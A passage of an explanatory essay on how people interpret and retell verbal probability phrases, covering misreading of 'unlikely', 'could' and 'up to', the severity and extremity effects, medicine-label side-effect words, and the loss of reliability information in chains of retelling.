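The mismatch also causes problems for official scales, most of which are symmetrical. On the ICD 203 scale, typical readings of "likely" fall well inside the official band, but typical readings of "unlikely" are 16% to 20%, at or below the bottom of its 20–45% band. An analyst who correctly writes "unlikely" for a 40% probability will therefore lead many readers to think it is half that.

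### Why the disagreement goes unnoticed

Speakers underestimate how much readers differ in interpreting the same phrase. Brun and Teigen (1988) asked medical doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would include 90% of other doctors' readings. On average the ranges included less than 65% of those readings. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994) gave auditors the same kind of task with 23 phrases, and their ranges included 56%.

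Teigen's peer-reviewed survey *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) cites both studies for the conclusion that readings vary more widely than most people seem aware of. Vogel and colleagues repeat this conclusion, citing the 1988 study. Teigen co-wrote that study, so the study of auditors is more independent support. People may underestimate the variation partly because they tend to make their ranges too narrow when they estimate all sorts of quantities, not just the meanings of phrases. Whatever the cause, a doctor speaking to a patient is likely to underestimate how widely readings of a phrase vary.

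The way people use phrases also makes the problem hard to notice. Individuals are consistent over time in what they mean by a phrase, as Willems and colleagues report from earlier studies, so their own usage doesn't seem vague to them. People also largely agree on the order of phrases. In Kucharski's quiz, nobody ranked "almost no chance" above "will happen". Two colleagues who rank "very likely" above "likely" and "likely" above "unlikely" can talk for years without a contradiction, even if one means 60% by "likely" and the other 85%. They discover the difference only if somebody asks for a number. The Board of National Estimates had finished 29 reports before anyone asked Kent for one.

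### Side effects that sound too common

The errors described so far go in both directions. Some readers take "unlikely" to mean 5% and others 30%, so in a large audience the errors partly cancel out. But with medicine labels, nearly everyone errs in the same direction.

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomised trials in which people read a short leaflet about a drug and then estimated how often its side effects occurred. Some leaflets gave the frequencies using the European Commission's labels, and others gave numbers.

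| Label | Official meaning | How much higher readers of the label guessed than readers of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 11 points |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10 points |

In one of the trials, by Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), people who read that constipation was a "common" side effect guessed on average that 34% of patients would get it. Under the guideline, that label is only for side effects that affect fewer than one patient in ten. For "rare", the 10-point gap alone is about a hundred times the highest risk the label covers.

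Readers who were given numbers also overestimated the risk, but by less. Depending on the trial, only 9% to 50% of them gave the correct figure, even though it was in the leaflet. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some readers struggle with numbers, or that people think their own risk is higher than average.

Some of the gap at the rare end may come from rounding. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, 86% of answers ended in 0 or 5, and people who answer in multiples of five can't give a number between 0 and 5%. But the wording also changed what people said they would do, which rounding would not explain. On a six-point scale, readers of the numbers were more willing to take the drug than readers of the words, by 1.45 points for "very common" side effects, 0.9 for "common" ones and 0.4 for "rare" ones.

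Two British research groups ran all the trials, nearly all the participants were imagining an illness rather than suffering from one, and they answered straight after reading. Nobody followed up patients to see whether they took their pills. Still, the error ran in the same direction in all the trials, and different wording would probably not correct it. In a general-practice study that Büchter and colleagues cite, people gave the lowest readings to "rarely" and "almost never", but still took them to mean 7.5% and 9.9%. Everyday English may have no suitable phrase for a risk of one in ten thousand.

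### The severity effect

Readers may also take the same phrase to mean a different probability, usually a higher one, when the outcome is worse. Psychologists call this the severity effect. If the effect is strong, readers will assign different numbers to "a small chance of a power cut" and "a small chance of a national blackout lasting a month", even if the speaker meant 5% both times.

The effect of severity is hard to isolate because severe events differ from mild ones in other ways, including how often people think they happen (their assumed base rate). Readers combine a phrase with what they already know, so "It is likely to rain next June" suggests a higher number for Manchester than for Barcelona. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) showed that such expectations affect readings. An experiment that compares a severe event with a mild one may therefore be measuring a difference in assumed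 base rates. Since catastrophes are generally rarer than mishaps, base rates should usually lower readings of severe events and hide a severity effect.

Weber and Hilton (1990) confirmed the influence of base rates but, according to Willems and colleagues, also found evidence that an event's severity and emotional tone matter. To separate severity from base rates, Harris and Corner (2011) designed experiments on environmental risks that kept the event equally rare and changed only the harm it did. People still gave higher numbers for the worse outcome. Assumed base rates can therefore distort the severity effect, but they do not seem to fully account for it.

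Politeness is another explanation for the severity effect. Teigen describes research by Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) on the idea that considerate speakers soften bad news. A doctor may say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when she thinks it probably is, and keep "probably" for cases where she is almost sure. A patient who expects this will adjust the number upwards, and more for cancer than for a cold. Patients often recognise such understatement correctly, so on this account the severity effect sometimes reflects an accurate understanding of what the speaker meant. The effect should be weaker when the speaker has no reason to be tactful. Someone reading "a small chance of a national blackout" in a technical report has little reason to think that Haas was softening the news.

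The effect could also come from the cost of being wrong. A reader who underestimates a serious danger may pay far more than one who overestimates it, so it makes sense to lean towards the higher number. The best guess depends on the two costs. If guessing a point too low costs *u*, and guessing a point too high costs *o*, the cheapest guess is the figure with a share

u / (u + o)

of the plausible values below it. Suppose a reader is unsure what a writer means by "unlikely", and the plausible values are spread like the Dutch answers. If both errors cost the same, the share is one half and the reader should pick the median. If guessing too low costs 19 times as much, the share is 95% and the reader should pick 36%.

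That calculation is a good reason to prepare as if the risk were 36%, but not to believe or tell someone else that it is. The explanation requires people to let the consequences of an error influence the number they report. Unlike the politeness explanation, it predicts a severity effect in impersonal reports as well as at the bedside, because a reader can be afraid of underestimating a danger whoever describes it.

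There is some weak evidence against an effect of severity. Two of the twelve sentences in the Dutch survey described bad outcomes, a strike and a fully booked hotel, and Willems and colleagues found no systematic difference between those and the others. But neither outcome is very serious. A badly designed test could also easily find an effect by accident, because average readings of the same phrase in the survey differed by up to 20 points between sentences that the researchers had chosen to be neutral.

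Teigen also notes that speakers sometimes need strong language to alert the public to a serious hazard, as on tobacco packets. Readers who know this may discount a warning and infer a lower number than they normally would from the same phrase. A patient who expects tact from a doctor could therefore take "likely" to mean a higher probability than would someone who expects exaggeration from a public campaign.

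## What "could", "may", "possible" and "up to" convey

"Unlikely" and "likely" are vague, but each rules out part of the probability scale. Words such as "could", "may" and "possible" rule out almost nothing, because they mean only that an event can happen, which is true at any probability above zero. The headline "AI could black out the country for a week" would be accurate whether Ruth Haas had put the probability at 0.1% or 60%. In either case, the headline "AI could run the grid for decades without a serious failure" would also be accurate.

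### The numbers readers supply

Readers still infer a number from these words, and it is rarely small. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed the answers of 5,174 people who took Kucharski's online quiz. The table gives the median answer for several phrases and the range after excluding the lowest and highest 10% of answers.

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
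| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |

"Could" has an upper limit because listeners expect a speaker who thinks an event is probable to say so, and therefore take "could" to mean something less. The lower limit causes more trouble. At least nine in ten people put "could happen" at 15% or higher, so a writer who uses "could" for a 1% risk will lead nearly everyone to overestimate it.

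Any unlikely event could happen, so "could" is logically weaker than "unlikely". Yet the typical reader assigns "could" twice the probability. If a colleague retells Haas's estimate of 5% to 10% as "could", that reader thinks of 40%, four to eight times what she estimated, although the colleague has said nothing false.

Choosing "might" over "could" to tone a claim down, as some writers do, probably makes no difference. When the quiz asked which of the two conveyed a higher probability, answers split almost evenly, according to Kucharski.

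The 40% figure is probably closest to what readers assume when they know little about an event. Kucharski explains in *CAPphrase* that participants entered a percentage for each phrase without being given an event. Headlines name an event, and few people would give "an asteroid could destroy London this year" a 40% chance. Thimons also points out that the participants were mostly well-educated native English speakers.

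British officials use "realistic possibility" to mean a 40% to 50% chance, but the median reader takes it to mean 60%. The phrase often appears in headlines. When a newspaper copies it from an official assessment without the definition, most readers therefore infer a higher probability than the officials intended.

### Why headlines use possibility words

The most obvious reason headlines use "could" is that it is short. A phrase like "has a 5% to 10% chance, in one engineer's judgment, of causing" would fill most headlines by itself. "Could" also feels safer legally. A newspaper that says a company's software will cause an accident may have to defend that prediction, while a claim that it could cause one is hard to disprove. This protection is only partial, because a damaging suggestion can still bring a complaint.

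A word like "could" or "may" also lets the writer avoid choosing a number. This is convenient when experts have given different estimates, and it is honest when the only expert quoted said just "it could happen", because any percentage would be invented. The objection to "could" applies when the source did give a number.

Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, asked people to judge predictions based on a range of results, some naming the most common result and others an extreme one. Participants considered the two kinds equally correct. They found predictions of common results more useful but extreme ones more interesting, which gives an editor choosing one figure for a headline a reason to prefer the extreme.

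Science Norway's *This could happen at two degrees of global warming* reports on a study in *Nature*. A picture caption in the article says that droughts in important farming areas would be an estimated 10% more frequent in a world two degrees warmer, but that the increase "could be as high as 50 per cent". The caption is fair because it gives both figures. Someone who repeated only the "could" part would pass on a figure five times the estimate.

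### "Can" and the top of the range

People use "could" and "can" for the largest outcome in a range in ordinary sentences as well as in headlines. Psychologists call this the extremity effect. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, demonstrated it in four experiments. Participants saw how a product's performance varied and wrote natural sentences about it with "will" or "can". In one example, laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours, or 2.5 hours, but "can" last 3.5 hours. The pattern was the same for bad outcomes as for good ones.

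Describing a range this way is reasonable, because "can" marks the limit of what the battery is able to do. But it may mislead listeners who haven't seen the range. In a fifth experiment, Teigen and Filkuková found that people understood "can" as "possible" but still took can-statements to describe probable outcomes. Speakers therefore use "can" for results that are rare because they are extreme, and listeners think those results are fairly likely.

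Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, tested whether the same thing happens with climate forecasts, using graphs and statements about future warming, sea level and related issues in five experiments. Participants again used "can" for the highest values, whatever their probability, and again believed such outcomes had a substantial chance of happening. The pattern held in Norwegian and English, and for "could", "may" and "possible".

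*How much will the sea level rise?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2017) shows the size of the gap more clearly. American participants recruited online saw a bar chart of projected rises for 2100, which ranged from 10 to 18 inches. The middle values were most common, and each end made up about a tenth of the projections. Participants filled in the blank in a sentence such as "It is possible that the sea will rise … inches" and then estimated the chance that this rise would happen.

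Of the people who completed the "possible" sentence, 37% chose the highest projected rise or a higher one, and 10% chose the lowest or a lower one. On average, the rises they chose appeared in 25% of the projections, but they estimated the chance at 58%. In the "unlikely" group, 90% chose an extreme value, mostly a rise greater than any projection had produced, yet their average estimate of its chance was 25%. Each group had only about thirty people, so the percentages are rough.

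People with stronger beliefs about climate change were no more likely to pick an extreme rise. This suggests that a reporter can choose the top figure after "could" without meaning to alarm anyone.

Part of the gap might come from people reading a rise of 14 inches as "at least 14 inches", since the sea has to pass 14 inches to reach 18. On that reading, the rises chosen for the "possible" sentence appeared in about 50% of projections, close to the 58% that participants gave. But this can't explain the answers of people who chose the top value, because only a tenth of projections showed a rise of 18 inches or more. When Juanchich and colleagues later asked people how they understood such predictions, only a minority read them as a minimum or maximum, and those who did gave no higher probabilities.

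The same 2023 research found a limit to the extremity effect. The earlier experiments gave participants the probability phrase and asked only for the outcome, but here 114 British participants filled in both blanks in "It is … that the battery will last for … hours". Only 15% chose an extreme duration. The majority named the most common duration and called it "likely", "expected" or something similar, and just 4% wrote "possible". The researchers dropped more than a quarter of the sentences because they made no sense, but 121 Americans who chose from a menu had much the same preference for middle durations.

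People seem to favour extreme outcomes when they are using a word such as "possible", but not in general. The sentence had no room for "can" or "could", so this did not test those words directly. If they have the same effect as "possible", a reporter who begins a sentence with "could" is more likely to finish it with the top figure than one who begins with "is expected to".

People still overestimated the probability when they chose the battery life freely. The British participants gave their chosen battery life a 64% chance on average, although only about 30% of the batteries on the chart had lasted that long. In a version of the study where they could choose a range of durations, participants judged fairly accurately how many batteries fell in it, but their estimates of its probability followed the chart much less closely. They could read the graph but made errors when they had to turn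 a count into a chance.

Whether people name the top or the bottom of a range depends on what the listener cares about. Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková (2014) asked participants what rent was possible for a flat. Participants named the highest rent when advising someone who wanted to let the flat, but most named the lowest when advising someone looking for a home. In another experiment in the same paper, listeners seemed partly aware that speakers describe the top of a range, so they may partly correct for it.

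Distrust of the speaker may also matter. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, by Filkukova and Teigen, reports five experiments in which people judged how often the advertised effects and side effects of drugs, cosmetics and other products occurred. People thought that side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits. The severity effect could explain this, but so could scepticism, since companies choose which benefits to advertise but have to disclose the side effects.

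### Why "possible" divides readers

The disagreement that Mosteller and Youtz found over "possible" probably arises because the word has two ordinary uses. It can mean simply "not impossible", and someone who understands it this way may well choose a number near zero. It can also mean a likelihood somewhere between "unlikely" and "likely", and someone who understands it that way will give a number near 50%.

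An average hides this kind of split. *A pragmatic view of verbal probabilities* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) reports that studies usually put "possible" at 40% to 50%. If half of an audience took the word to mean 5% and the other half 50%, however, the average would be 27.5%, which nobody had in mind. Most people's answers for "unlikely" are fairly close to the typical one, so a writer who assumes the average makes a smaller error.

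The surrounding words can show which meaning applies. In a list that runs "unlikely, possible, likely", "possible" clearly means a probability between the other two. In "the police have not ruled it out, so an accident is possible", it means only that an accident hasn't been ruled out. Headlines seldom have room for such context, so "AI disaster possible, engineer says" could mean either.

Most official vocabularies, including Kent's chart and the IPCC's list, avoid the problem by leaving out "possible". But IPCC reports often use it, and Juanchich and Sirota think IPCC authors tend to mean "about as likely as not". If so, a reader who takes "possible" in the yes-or-no sense will underestimate the risk, whereas most errors with "could" are overestimates. Barnes (2016) counted the alternative "cannot be ruled out", along with "risk remains", among the phrases too indeterminate to be useful.

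### Quoting one end of a range

Imagine that a second engineer puts the probability of a blackout at 10% to 20%. A reporter who wants one figure writes "up to 20%". Literally, that means anything from zero to 20%, so the reporter has widened the range while showing readers only the top of it. This wording comes easily to people. "Up to" was the phrase Teigen and Filkuková's participants most often added when they wrote sentences with "can". The next person to repeat the claim may drop "up to", which turns an estimate centred on 15% into a flat 20%.

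Quoting the bottom of the range is not neutral either. "At least 10%" literally allows 90%, but listeners usually expect a figure close to 10% because they assume a speaker with 90% in mind would have said so. Teigen and his colleagues showed in a series of experiments that the choice of end also suggests whether the quantity is large or small. If prices run from $100 to $150, "more than $100" suggests that the product is expensive, while "less than $150" suggests that it is affordable.

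Probabilities work in the same way. Hohle and Teigen (2018) told some people that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size and others that the chance was "under 50%". Both statements fit a 40% chance. When asked for reasons, the first group mostly explained why the glacier would melt, and the second why the melting would slow down. By the same logic, "more than 5%" makes Haas's estimate a warning, and "less than 10%" makes it a reassurance.

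Halberg and Teigen (2009) counted phrases for money, distance and duration in news reports and found "more than" far more often than "less than" for similar amounts. "Less than" was common only with very small numbers. As a result, "less than 40 papers" sounds like criticism of an academic, while "more than 30 papers" can be read as a rough count. These studies concentrated on "more than" and "less than", so it would be a guess to say that "up to" behaves like "less than". Both set an upper limit, but people often use "up to" to emphasise how high that limit is.

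People may also trust a speaker less for giving only one end of a range. Howe and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted worst-case climate predictions less than predictions that gave the complete range. Giving both ends is therefore better, but some people consider every value in a range equally likely (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015). They will think the second engineer's 20% is as well supported as her 15%.

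### Revised forecasts

Retellers often report how a forecast has changed instead of how likely the event now is. Bookmakers say "the odds have shortened" when an event has become more likely. The phrase would be true if the odds went from 100-1 to 50-1, or about 1% to about 2%, and also if they went from 3-1 to 2-1, or 25% to 33%. The first change doubles the risk but leaves the event very unlikely, while the second increases the risk by a third and makes the event a serious prospect. A headline reporting that the risk had doubled would make the first change sound like the bigger news.

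An earlier estimate also affects the words people choose for a new one. Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010) found that people who saw a probability rise from 30% to 60% typically called the event "probable", while those who saw it fall from 90% to 60% called it "not certain". Someone who hears only the phrase can't tell that both describe 60%. Speakers also chose negative phrases to correct somebody who had put the chances too high, and positive ones to correct somebody who had put them too low.

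An answer can mislead when it is quoted without the question. Suppose Haas thinks there is at least a 90% chance that a blackout won't happen. An interviewer asks her, "So a blackout is coming?" and she replies, "That's far from certain." In the conversation, her reply corrects an exaggeration. Quoted alone, it sounds as if she thinks a blackout is fairly probable but has a few doubts.

Words that give one end of a range can imply a change where none took place. In Teigen (2008), people told that tomorrow's temperature would be "above" a certain number of degrees expected it to be warmer than today, and those told "below" expected it to be colder. A report that Haas puts the risk "above 5%" may therefore suggest that she has raised her estimate. Løhre and colleagues (2019) also found that experts who revised an estimate seemed more consistent if they used "more than" both times than if they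 switched to "less than", which suggested that they had changed their minds. By choosing which end of each range to quote, a reporter can thus make a small adjustment look like a reversal, or a reversal look like a small adjustment.

### "May cause", "can cause" and "causes"

Many science headlines claim that one thing causes another, and their wording affects how causal the link seems as well as how probable. *How Readers Understand Causal and Correlational Expressions Used in News Headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by the extent to which one thing caused the other. Readers distinguished three levels. They judged direct statements such as "makes" and "increases" to be the most causal, followed by "can make" and "can increase". "Might cause", "linked" and "associated with" came last, and readers did not consistently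 tell them apart.

To a scientist, "associated with" and "might cause" mean quite different things. The first means that two things occur together, perhaps because a third thing produces both, while the second suggests that one causes the other. If a study found only a correlation, an editor who changes "might cause" to "linked to" makes the headline more accurate, but most readers will understand it the same way. If the editor changes "might" to "can", most readers will understand it as a stronger claim.

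"Penicillin can cause a rash" states an established fact about some patients, whereas "might" would leave open whether it ever does. A reteller who changes "AI might cause blackouts" to "AI can cause blackouts" therefore implies that somebody has shown how, which may turn a conjecture into a finding.

Adams and colleagues measured how causal a claim seemed, which is separate from how probable the outcome is. For example, penicillin can certainly cause a fatal allergic reaction but very rarely does.

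## What people drop and alter when they retell an estimate

Readers differ over what a phrase means, but whether an estimate gets worse each time someone repeats it depends on what people do with the phrase they hear. A small model makes this easier to see.

Suppose each person carries a private dictionary, which is a list of probability phrases with a number next to each. Anna has an estimate and picks the phrase whose number is closest to it. Ben hears the phrase, looks it up in his own dictionary and comes away with the number he finds there. If *x* is Anna's estimate and d_A(w) is the number she attaches to the phrase *w*, she picks the phrase for which

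|d_A(w) − x|

is smallest. Ben ends up with d_B(w).

### When the drift stops

If everyone uses the same dictionary to turn numbers into words and back, an estimate loses precision only at the first retelling, as with a shared set of bins. Suppose the entries are "very unlikely" at 5%, "unlikely" at 20%, "even chance" at 50%, "likely" at 75% and "almost certain" at 95%. Anna's estimate of 30% becomes "unlikely", and everyone after her takes that to mean 20%. With this dictionary, an estimate never shifts by more than 15 points, half the widest gap between neighbouring entries.

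People can attach different numbers to the same phrase without the error growing at each retelling. Suppose Anna describes a 30% chance as "unlikely". Ben may take that to mean 12%, but if he uses phrases the same way when he speaks as when he listens, "unlikely" is still the closest phrase to his 12%. He therefore repeats it to Carla, who may take it to mean 25%. The tenth listener's number may be far from Anna's 30%, but on average it is no further away than the second listener's.

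An estimate keeps changing as it is retold only if people attach different probabilities to the same phrases and someone changes the phrase. The phrase can easily change when one person types the number she inferred into a spreadsheet and a colleague later turns it back into words. People also understand phrases that they would never use themselves. Most of the phrases the London trainee surgeons listed were not listed by any colleague, so a surgeon who heard one would probably replace it with one he preferred. A speaker may also choose a new phrase out of tact.

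In an invented example, an engineer who puts a risk at 10% writes that it is "unlikely". A risk manager reads that as 20%, the median reading in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, and enters 20% in a spreadsheet. A press officer sees only the spreadsheet. He uses "remote" for about 5%, "possible" for about 25% and "likely" for about 70%, so he writes "possible". A newspaper reader takes this to mean about 37%, a little below the usual reading of the word. The estimate has nearly quadrupled, although everyone used the words in ordinary ways.

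The same 10% can also shrink. An intelligence analyst who follows ICD 203 writes it as "very unlikely". A reader who doesn't know the scale takes the phrase to mean 5%, again the median in the survey, and writes that down. A second analyst finds that 5% sits on the boundary between two bins and picks the lower one, "almost no chance", which the next reader takes to mean 2%.

| | Rising chain | Falling chain |
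|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10% | 10% |
| First phrase | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Number the reader writes down | 20% | 5% |
| Second phrase | Possible | Almost no chance |
| Number the last reader infers | 37% | 2% |

Low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, since 10% can drop by at most ten points but rise by up to ninety. The two chains end at an average of 19.5%, almost twice the original 10%. If misreadings were random, people at the end of many such chains would therefore overestimate small risks on average and underestimate near-certainties, which have more room to fall.

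The model assumes that each person passes on some statement of how likely the event is. In experiments, many people don't.

### The forecast without its reliability

In the economics paper *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (first circulated as "Lost in Transmission"), Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) had 540 Americans listen to recorded opinions, each roughly a minute long, on house prices in an unnamed city and the revenue of an unnamed retailer. The participants then recorded a voice message passing each one on. Their chance of winning $20 was highest if their message changed listeners' beliefs by as much as the original did. Another 1,510 people heard either the originals or the retellings and answered questions about them.

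The researchers separately varied the level of the original forecasts, meaning whether they predicted a rise or a fall, and their reliability, meaning how far a listener should trust them. Some speakers cited respectable sources, sounded fluent or called themselves "highly confident", while others stumbled, cited poor sources or admitted that they weren't at all confident.

Graeber and colleagues measured what retelling lost by testing how well listeners could still tell the versions apart. Among people who heard the originals, those who got the high forecast and those who got the low one differed by 1.37 standard deviations in what they thought the speaker had predicted. Among people who heard retellings, the gap was 0.88, a loss of a little over a third. The corresponding gap for reliability fell from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss of about 90%. The researchers described this as nearly three times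 the loss for the forecast level, but in the 2026 version of the paper, *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2026), they write "more than twice", which fits these figures better.

Depending on who coded them, 87% to 95% of the voice messages stated the level of the forecast, but only 30% to 45% mentioned its reliability at all. The average message was half as long as the original, but lack of time doesn't explain the omissions. Even the longest tenth of messages, which were about as long as the originals, mentioned reliability less than 30% of the time. Their speakers used the extra words to repeat more of the arguments. More than half of the extra loss of reliability information came from messages that kept some signs of reliability but dropped others.

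Retelling made reliable forecasts sound less certain and unreliable ones sound more certain, by about the same amount, so forecasts did not sound more certain overall. People who heard the original forecasts moved their own beliefs about house prices and revenue roughly twice as far after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while people who heard retellings moved theirs about equally far after both.

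A second version of the experiment, with 181 retellers and 834 listeners, comes closer to the retelling of a probability estimate because the originals contained numbers. A speaker might predict that revenue would fall by about 8% and add that he was more than 90% confident, or only 10% confident. About 45% of the retellers repeated the forecast figure, and about 25% repeated the confidence figure. Listeners to the retellings lost 12.8% of the difference in level, an estimate too rough to distinguish from no loss, and 88.8% of the difference in reliability. People who heard the originals had rated the confident speaker 44 points higher than the unconfident one, on a scale of 0 to 100 for the chance that the forecast was roughly right. A loss of 88.8% would leave about five of those points.

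How far this applies to Ruth Haas's blackout estimate depends on how a reteller understands it. Someone who hears "There is a 10% chance of a blackout" may take it as a statement about the level of a risk, and most people would then pass on at least the gist of the number. They may instead take it as a prediction that there will be a blackout, from someone who is only 10% sure. Retellers tend to drop such information about reliability, which would leave "an engineer predicts a blackout". Graeber and colleagues did not test which way people take such a sentence, and the wording around it probably matters.

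### Why reliability doesn't come to mind

The retellers thought reliability mattered. When the researchers asked how much passing on each feature would raise the chance of a bonus, the average answers were 71% for level and 68% for reliability. The loss of reliability was still 65% when the researchers told people that both features counted equally towards the bonus. In another test, 97 people chose which feature would decide their payment, and 62% chose reliability. Nearly everyone then passed on the feature they had picked, so reliability isn't especially hard to put into words.

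Retellers remembered how reliable a speaker was, but this didn't come to mind while they were talking. Minutes after hearing a forecast and recording their own message, they could still distinguish reliable speakers from unreliable ones as accurately as people who had just heard the forecast.

Graeber and colleagues put a reminder on the recording page, in large red type, that the bonus depended equally on level and reliability. Nearly 80% of the messages from the 244 retellers who saw it mentioned reliability, and the loss of reliability information fell to 39%. But the loss of level information rose to 53%, compared with 40% among people who had the same incentives and no reminder. Perhaps people who concentrate on the caveats have less attention left for the forecast.

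In ordinary conversation, people rarely ask how reliable information is. Researchers used a language model to classify about 800,000 lines of recorded British conversation. It identified 70,974 questions, of which only 102 explicitly asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only at second hand, such as a news item or a weather forecast, only two asked this.

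Expressions of reliability resemble each other more than arguments do. "Maybe" and "I'm quite sure" fit any subject, whereas a point about building permits belongs to a forecast about house prices. Graeber and colleagues argue that this makes a particular "maybe" harder to recall. In the conversations they studied, expressions of reliability were about 40% more similar in meaning to each other than statements about the forecast's level were.

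These experiments covered a single retelling between strangers, and the listeners couldn't ask how sure the original speaker had been. Even paid analysts working from a written text sometimes drop expressions of uncertainty. Graeber and colleagues cite a 2014 RAND review by Gompert and colleagues of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons. The executive summary left out several of the full report's qualifiers, and the conclusions became more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command.

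Retellers can also leave out who made an estimate. Hubner, Coronel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Do People Value Expertise?* that signs of a source's expertise drop out when people pass science information to one another. Chains of language models similarly lose hedges quickly, according to *Lost Before Translation* (2026).

### Dropping the hedge and dropping the claim

Graeber and colleagues required participants to record a message about every forecast, but in conversation people can leave out whatever they like. Liu and Fox Tree (2012), in *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, studied how listeners retell exact quantities from spontaneous speech. The speakers had hedged some quantities, marked others with "like" (as in "it took, like, twenty minutes") and stated the rest plainly. When listeners retold the conversation, they were less likely to report a hedged quantity than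 a plain one or one marked with "like".

In a second experiment, listeners answered questions on their own and remembered details better after a hedge than after "like". Liu and Fox Tree concluded that people leave out hedged information they still remember, and that listeners treat a hedge as a hint about what is reliable enough to repeat. The comparison was with quantities marked by "like", so the result doesn't show that people remember a hedged figure better than a plain one.

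Both this study and the voice-message experiments are about losing uncertainty, but the losses they describe affect listeners in opposite ways. Suppose Haas says, "I'd guess perhaps 10%, but I'm really not sure." If a colleague drops the hedge and reports that Haas puts the risk at 10%, the listener takes her guess too seriously. If he drops the claim, the listener never learns that an engineer is worried and keeps his earlier view, which for many people is that the risk is negligible.

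When people repeat hedged estimates less often than plain ones, the mix of claims in circulation changes. Suppose eight of ten engineers hedge their estimates and two don't. If people repeat a quarter of the hedged estimates and half of the plain ones, the public hears two hedged estimates and one plain one. Plain estimates rise from a fifth of what the engineers said to a third of what the public hears. The public gets a more confident picture than the engineers gave, but checking each retelling against its source would not reveal this, because every retelling is word-perfect.

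The two findings fit together if people first decide whether a claim is worth repeating and then how to phrase it. A hedge makes them less likely to repeat the claim, and those who do repeat it tend to drop the hedge. Neither experiment followed both decisions in the same people, so the relative size of the two effects in ordinary conversation is unknown. It probably varies with the topic. People may repeat a startling claim about AI however tentative it was, and then losing the hedge would matter more.

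### Numbers that bend towards expectation

A reteller who includes a number can still get it wrong, and the errors may lean in one direction. Ohio State University's *You create your own false information, study finds* (2019) describes an experiment in which Coronel, Poulsen and Sweitzer showed 110 people short descriptions of four social issues with statistics, then unexpectedly asked them to write down the figures. On two issues the figures matched what most people expect, for example that more Americans support same-sex marriage than oppose it, and participants usually remembered correctly which figure was larger. On the other two, the figures contradicted common beliefs. The number of Mexican immigrants in the United States fell from 12.8 million in 2007 to 11.7 million in 2014, but many participants remembered an increase.

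Some readers recalled both figures exactly but swapped them. Eye-tracking showed their gaze going back and forth between the unexpected numbers, so they had not been reading carelessly. The extra attention did not help them remember which figure came first.

The researchers then ran the task as a chain, in which each person saw the figures the previous person had written from memory. The true change was a fall of about 1.1 million. On average, the first person in a chain reported a rise of 900,000, and the last reported a rise of about 4.6 million.

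A few people who write down very large numbers can pull up averages like these, so the typical chain may have strayed less. Coronel also pointed out that explaining why the figures were surprising might have helped people remember them, and that the experiment lacked features of real conversation that could limit the errors. The researchers measured what people in earlier tests believed, but not what each participant expected.

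The dictionary model can't produce this kind of drift, because the chains passed numbers along without turning them into words. Keeping the figure therefore doesn't fully protect an estimate. If Haas lowered her estimate from 15% to 10%, and her audience assumed that experts were growing more worried about AI, some of them might well remember that she had raised it from 10% to 15%. This is only a plausible extension of the experiment, since the immigration figures were about the past and nobody had to remember a probability.

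Statistics also fade faster than anecdotes. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann gave people information about products either as a statistic about many reviews or as the story of a single one. After a day, the statistic's effect on beliefs had shrunk by 73%, compared with 32% for the story's. Someone who reads on Monday that Haas puts the risk at 5% to 10%, next to a vivid description of a hospital without power, will probably remember and retell the description better than the percentage by Wednesday.

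Retelling also changes the tone of news stories. When Melumad, Meyer and Kim had people retell news one after another, the accounts lost facts and became more opinionated and more negative, according to the American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022). A more negative tone could make the same estimate of a disaster's probability sound higher, but the experiment did not measure how people interpreted probabilities.

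### Summaries of summaries

Some loss is unavoidable when people shorten a text. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) separated this loss from the effect of passing a summary from person to person. They took the abstracts of 16 widely discussed papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One online worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, the next cut that summary to 500, and others continued through 250 and 125 to 64, about the length of a headline. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstract, so any difference between the two sets comes from the retelling and not the shortening. The researchers collected eight summaries of each kind for every abstract at every length.

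The chained summaries lost more than the direct ones, as expected from earlier work such as a 2015 study by Moussaïd and colleagues, in which content dwindled as it passed from person to person. Less predictably, the chained summaries lost conclusions more than peripheral facts. At the same length, they gave a paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries did. Of the facts that survived intact at the shortest length, those about the participants made up 29% in the chained summaries and 14% in the direct ones, while conclusions made up 4% and 13%.

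In one of the papers, coffee drinkers died at a higher rate than other people, but the association reversed once the researchers allowed for other factors such as smoking. One chain kept the main quantities for several steps, but lost the reversal as the summaries got shorter and ended up contradicting the paper. A conditional estimate can lose its condition in the same way. A worker who has to retell Haas's forecast in 125 characters has little reason to think that the handover to AI systems matters more than the length of the blackout, and if they leave the handover out, the next worker never sees that condition.

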